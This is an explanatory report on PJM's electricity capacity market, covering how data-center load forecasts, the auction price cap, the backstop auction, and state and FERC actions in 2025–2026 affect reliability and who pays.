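PJM cites a review by the consulting firm E3 that supported its new accreditation method, but support for the general method does not settle whether PJM should use summer or winter ratings within it.

SemiAnalysis and the Market Monitor disagree less than their headlines suggest. Their estimates of how much data centers and modeling added to the cost of the 2025/26 auction total $16 billion, which is more than the whole auction cost, so the estimates must overlap. Better modeling would have given PJM more room to absorb data centers in 2024 and 2025, but it would not have met all the demand PJM now forecasts. The 3,800 MW of uncounted capacity that SemiAnalysis finds would cover only 56% of the shortfall in the July 2026 auction.

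### How reliable is the load forecast?

Through the auctions, customers pay for data centers that PJM expects as well as those already running. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion effect in the December 2025 auction came from data centers that had not yet been built. If some of them never open, other customers will have paid higher prices for demand that did not exist.

Developers ask local utilities for connections, and the utilities use those requests to forecast large new loads. PJM adds these forecasts to its estimate of ordinary demand. A developer may approach several utilities before choosing a site, so the same project can appear more than once. Some developers apply before they have a tenant or financing, because a place in line is valuable even if they never build.

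Utility Dive reported that in autumn 2025, PJM staff proposed checking for duplicate projects and requiring large customers to post financial security for the capacity they plan to use. This requirement should discourage developers from reserving power they are unlikely to need. It would do less about projects that fail later. In July 2026, Utility Dive reported that local opposition was growing and that developers had canceled some major projects.

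Overestimating data center demand is costly when the capacity price can rise. An extra 1,000 MW of demand in the forecast raises the reliability requirement by about 940 MW. With the round numbers used earlier, that adds about $47 per MW-day to the capacity price, or $2.3 billion over a year, even if the data centers never open.

In its January 2026 forecast, PJM expects summer peak demand to grow by 2.4% a year over 20 years, up from 2% in the previous forecast. It expects the peak to rise by about 82,000 MW over 15 years, to 239,000 MW. PJM slightly lowered its forecast for the nearer years, which suggests that some projects were late or had dropped out. A New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), puts PJM's projection for 2030 at 183,000 MW, up from 156,000 MW in 2026. It also argues that doubt about data-center growth discourages investment in new power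 plants. An inflated forecast could therefore raise prices without attracting the supply that high prices should bring.

The consulting firm Charles River Associates (2026) reviewed PJM's data-center forecasting and based its own forecasts on demand for computing. It tied growth to the spread of AI, assuming that adoption would reach 90% for individual use around 2032 and for work around 2041. In its unconstrained forecast, data centers' power needs grow 17% a year until 2032 and 3% a year afterward. The firm noted that data centers using temporary on-site generators would affect the grid later, and it stressed that none of its forecasts was final.

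This approach avoids counting one project twice, but it depends heavily on guesses about how people will use AI. It also cannot be used to identify which data centers will open in a particular year, which is information required for the auction. PJM's 2025 forecast had data-center demand rising 42% between 2026/27 and 2027/28. A one-year increase is not directly comparable with a long-term average of 17%, but growth that fast leaves little room for construction delays.

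### What the shortfalls mean

In its July 2025 auction, PJM bought only 139 MW more capacity than its reliability requirement. The December 2025 auction for 2027/28 was the first in which the whole region fell short, according to PJM (2025). PJM first reported a gap of 6,623 MW, then lowered the figure to 6,517 MW after counting customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices rise. The July 2026 auction for 2028/29 left a gap of 6,831 MW.

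New demand explains most of the first shortfall. PJM's peak forecast rose by 5,250 MW between the July and December 2025 auctions, largely because of data centers and other large loads, while the capacity offered rose by only 956 MW.

Data centers turned a thin surplus of generating capacity into a shortage, which has lasted because new plants are slow to build. PJM says a very large data center can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, while developers now wait three to four years for gas turbines and large transformers. The region had also lost much of its spare capacity. Owners closed about 54,000 MW of plants between 2011 and 2023, when demand was flat and new gas plants could replace them. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24,000 MW of projects that had signed interconnection agreements.

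A higher price would have done little to close the gap in July 2026. In PJM's rerun without the cap, buyers would have paid $13.3 billion more and gotten only 77 MW of extra capacity. PJM argues that the cap does more harm over time by discouraging investment and encouraging owners to sell to neighboring regions.

PJM secured a reserve margin of 14.7%, short of its 20% target, but it should still have plenty of power on an ordinary day in 2028. If many plants failed at once during a severe cold spell or heat wave, PJM would run out of reserves sooner than if it had met the target, and it might have to cut power to some customers. The chance of such cuts is higher than the one day in ten years that PJM plans for.

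The gap also depends on the forecast of 21,470 MW of data-center demand for 2028/29. If about 7,300 MW of that demand did not appear, PJM would meet its requirement without another power plant, but customers would still owe the auction price.

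## What state officials and consumer advocates did

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission and the Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's utility regulators, asked FERC to hold a hearing on the 480 MW Susquehanna agreement. FERC rejected the agreement without a hearing, so it did not answer the regulators' questions about costs.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro asked FERC to base charges on how much a co-located load uses the grid, and to leave room for state policy. FERC's December 2025 ruling partly met the first request, since a campus can now pay for only the transmission service it reserves. In Maryland, State Senator Katie Fry Hester warned that costs could shift to other customers. Maryland customers share a capacity market with Pennsylvania but get none of the local tax revenue from a campus beside Susquehanna.

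After the July 2024 auction, the capacity price became more urgent than any one campus. Officials and advocates have since tried to cap the price, to exclude data centers from the demand used to set it, and to make data centers bring or pay for their own supply.

### Capping the price

Shapiro filed a complaint against PJM at FERC in December 2024, arguing that the auction's maximum price was too high. Other governors, including Wes Moore of Maryland, supported the complaint, according to *Capacity market price cap still needed to protect customers from paying windfalls* by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents residential utility customers. PJM settled early in 2025 by agreeing to a price cap of about $325 per MW-day and a floor of about $175 for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 delivery years.

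The collar replaces the top and bottom of PJM's sloping demand curve with flat limits. Buyers pay no more than the cap, however short of capacity the region is. Plant owners receive at least the floor, even in a surplus. They got the floor in return for the cap, but only the cap has affected prices so far.

The collar would have ended with the December 2025 auction. NCEL (2026), a network of environmental state legislators, published a letter dated February 9, 2026, in which lawmakers from PJM states urged PJM to keep the cap while it worked out new rules for large loads. On April 28, FERC approved an extension to 2028/29 and 2029/30. It found that the collar would protect customers while still signaling a need for new plants (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). In *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*, Camacho (2026) called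 the decision a win for the White House and the governors, led by Shapiro.

The cap saved buyers an estimated $26.4 billion in its first three auctions ($3.2 billion, $9.9 billion and $13.3 billion), about 35% of what they would have owed without it. PJM estimates that the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 without the cap. That year, the cap saves a household drawing 3 kilowatts at the system peak about $20 a month, if the household's supplier passes on the full auction price.

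These estimates come from rerunning each auction without the cap and leaving the owners' offers unchanged. The actual offers are the only ones available, but the cap may have influenced them. An owner who needed $400 per MW-day to keep an old plant open had little reason to offer it when the price could not exceed $325. If some of those owners had offered their plants in an uncapped auction, the price would have been lower than the simulation shows, and the cap would have saved less.

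PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel replied that obstacles to building still keep new plants from entering the market in time to compete, so a higher price would mostly be a windfall for existing plants.

The July 2026 auction seems to give Maryland only limited support. Two years of very high prices had brought in only 525 MW of new capacity, and PJM's rerun without the cap added just 77 MW. But the rerun used only capacity that owners had already offered, so it can't measure how many projects the cap deterred. The 525 MW could reflect either a weak response to high prices or the effect of the cap, which was in force for most of those two years.

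One uncapped auction would probably have changed little for a developer deciding whether to build a plant. The difference between $554.72 and $325 is worth about $84,000 per megawatt over a year, or about 4% of the cost of a new plant if it costs $2 million per megawatt. A developer would care much more about the price over the next 15 or 20 years, which no single auction sets.

### New Jersey's investigation

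In August 2025, New Jersey's legislature asked the state's Board of Public Utilities to investigate whether the capacity market was keeping the power supply reliable at the lowest possible cost. Average electricity bills in the state had risen by roughly 17% to 20% that year. The board published its findings, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a year later.

It concluded that the market had delivered lower prices and enough capacity for the region in the past, but could not do so under current conditions. Equipment shortages, permitting and siting slow new plants whatever the price. Because the auction guarantees a price for only one year, developers risk building a plant that never earns what they expected. PJM had reached much the same view in its own May 2026 report.

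The utility board thought longer price commitments might be necessary but warned that they carry risks for existing customers. Those customers would still have to pay for a 15-year contract signed to serve data centers if the data centers closed or never opened. The board called data centers the main source of the region's supply risk and said reforms should assign them the costs and risks of their electricity service.

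These findings weaken the arguments both for and against the cap. Lifting it for a year or two would probably bring little new supply, but keeping it would not remove the obstacles to building. The utility board also found that uncertainty about future auction rules deters investors, and repeated "temporary" caps add to that uncertainty. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reported that Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop".

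New Jersey has tried to get around PJM's auctions before. It set up a program to contract for new power plants itself, but a federal court struck down the program in *PPL EnergyPlus v. Solomon*, which left the state dependent on the auctions.

### Taking data centers out of the auction

A cap limits what customers pay for a shortage. Consumer advocates also want PJM to stop counting demand that may never appear and demand they think data centers should cover separately.

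State officials and consumer advocates began with PJM's demand forecast. David Lapp, who heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, asked PJM in an August 28 letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), to leave room to change the demand figures for the next auction. PJM planned to hold that auction in December 2026 but would not finish its new load forecast until about two months later. Lapp expected the new forecast to be lower, because PJM was checking utilities' large-load requests more strictly and local governments were becoming less willing to approve data centers. Exelon, for example, had cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18,000 MW to 11,000 MW in about seven months.

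David Mills, PJM's chief executive, refused a further adjustment on September 1, writing that it would require FERC's permission and create uncertainty about the schedule (Mills, 2026). It also would not lower anyone's bill, because demand would have to fall a long way before the price dropped below the cap.

Based on the July 2026 figures, Mills is right about small corrections. The price would have stayed near the cap until PJM removed about 7,300 MW of peak demand, the amount needed just to meet its reliability requirement. Exelon's cut of 7,000 MW is almost that large, but the projects involved would have opened over several years, and PJM may not have counted all of them for 2029/30. Similar cuts by several utilities could have lowered the price.

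Mills also pointed out that PJM had asked FERC to let it leave out new large loads that did not bring their own capacity, starting with the 2029/30 auction. In an August letter to Hester, Mills (2026) explained that PJM would exclude only growth beyond the 2028/29 forecast. The 21,470 MW of data centers already in that forecast would have stayed, along with most of their effect on the price.

FERC rejected the proposal on October 9. On November 18, state ratepayer advocates wrote to PJM asking it to delay the December auction. The Market Monitor also wanted a delay, and both argued that holding the auction then threatened reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

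PJM's board rejected their request the following week. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a late postponement "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". She said the price cap already protected customers and that leaving out data centers could cause PJM to buy too little capacity, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

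Maryland's advocate and counterparts from Delaware, Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania took the request to FERC on November 27. They asked for a separate auction for data center demand, so that the companies building data centers would pay for the capacity they need. They argued that PJM had enough time, because the delivery year was two and a half years away and PJM had held earlier auctions closer to the start of their delivery years. PJM answered on November 30 that the proposal was a "sweeping change" unsuited to an emergency case, and that uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts.

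The cap is a weaker argument against this request than it was against Lapp's letter in August, because the advocates now wanted to remove all data center demand. The Market Monitor estimates that doing so would have cut the cost of the July 2026 auction by $6.3 billion even with the collar in place. Conboy's point about reliability is more serious, because if PJM left data centers out and they opened anyway, the region would have bought no capacity to serve them. The advocates' separate auction is meant to prevent this, but PJM would have to design it, win approval and find enough new plants to supply it.

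Timing matters because the advocates doubt that FERC could order a rerun or refunds once the auction is over. PJM told Hester in August that rerunning a settled auction would go against precedent. As of December 2, FERC had not ruled, and PJM still planned to hold the auction on December 9.

### Making data centers bring or pay for their own supply

In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states joined two members of President Trump's cabinet at the White House to demand changes at PJM. Their statement of principles urged PJM to arrange long-term supply contracts for data centers and to extend the price caps, according to E&E News' *FERC commissioners praise efforts to address PJM reliability crisis*. The contracts would guarantee developers of new plants income for years, which the auction does not do.

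PJM (2026) published its own plan on January 16. Large customers that brought new generation would get a faster grid connection. Those that did not could still connect, but PJM would cut their power first in a shortage, an approach it called "connect and manage". PJM would also start work immediately on a backstop auction to buy new capacity that the regular auctions had failed to secure.

#### The backstop auction

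PJM filed the backstop plan with FERC on July 31, with a target of 6,831 MW, the shortfall from that month's auction. Contracts could last up to 15 years, according to the American Public Power Association. The plan let buyers and developers find each other and sign their own contracts, while PJM ran a central auction as a safety net. Projects that failed to find a buyer could bid in the central auction, but a bid was binding, so a developer could not leave for a better private offer (PJM, 2026). PJM's board had considered relying on voluntary sign-ups alone, but PJM (2026) said this gave too little assurance that anyone would buy the missing capacity.

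A backstop auction can pay new plants a high price without also paying it to every existing plant. Suppose the new plants needed $554.72 per MW-day, the uncapped price from PJM's rerun. Buying 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Raising the regular auction price to the same level would have cost an extra $13.3 billion and added almost no new capacity. The drawback is that the backstop commitment lasts 15 years, for a total of about $21 billion, and someone has to pay it even if demand falls short.

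The governors' principles called for contracts for data centers, but PJM's plan would charge the utilities and suppliers that serve all kinds of customers. FERC focused on this difference. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months while it examined how to divide the cost, what financial security suppliers must post, and the terms on which transmission owners could leave. FERC encouraged PJM to file a better version instead of waiting.

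PJM, which had planned to start taking offers the next day, postponed the auction. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM had wanted to finish the backstop before the December auction, so the delay meant that suppliers would enter that auction without knowing how much of the shortfall new contracts would cover.

#### Connect and manage

PJM's detailed version of "connect and manage" applied to new loads above 50 MW that could not show they were bringing new capacity. These loads would receive interim service and lose power before other customers in a shortage. Hester and other legislators had asked for such loads to be cut first, and Mills told her the plan would do "precisely" that.

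FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on October 9. The plan for cutting off these loads intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate among customers, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC accepted a common definition of "large load" and a registry of such customers, which should help PJM spot duplicate requests in its forecast but does not require customers to supply their own generation.

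In November, PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A combined review could make it easier to match a data center with new supply, but it would not change the price set in December.

### Why state retail rules matter

States, not FERC, regulate what utilities charge their customers. PJM can assign more of the capacity cost to a supplier with many new data centers, but it can't decide which of that supplier's customers pay.

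Suppose PJM charges a utility $100 million a year for backstop capacity because of 1,000 MW of new data centers. The utility also serves 4,000 MW of ordinary demand. If state rules spread the charge evenly by peak demand, ordinary customers pay $80 million for capacity they did not need. If the state puts data centers in a separate class and assigns the charge to them, ordinary customers pay none of it.

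PJM therefore said the backstop could succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In a letter that the Maryland Office of People's Counsel published, consumer advocates had complained that an earlier version of PJM's plans left states to "figure out the details and who pays later". PJM is right about who has the legal authority, and FERC's October ruling reinforced the point. But the advocates' complaint is fair, because PJM decides how much capacity to buy and how to divide the first bill, and states can only work with the result.

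New Jersey also has less control over electricity prices than some other states. Customers there can choose their supplier, and state law bars the utility board from setting the price those suppliers charge for generation. The board expects to use a state law passed in 2026 to assign more costs to data centers.

Virginia has more direct control because its main utility, Dominion, owns power plants and charges regulated rates for their output. In November 2025, the state's regulators approved a separate rate class, starting in 2027, for customers of 25 MW or more. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less.

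Minimum payments like these protect Dominion's other customers if a project fails. They offer much less protection when data centers open and run as planned, because the extra demand still raises the regional capacity price. Virginia can decide how to divide Dominion's costs among Virginians, but it cannot reimburse a household in Maryland or New Jersey for a higher auction price.
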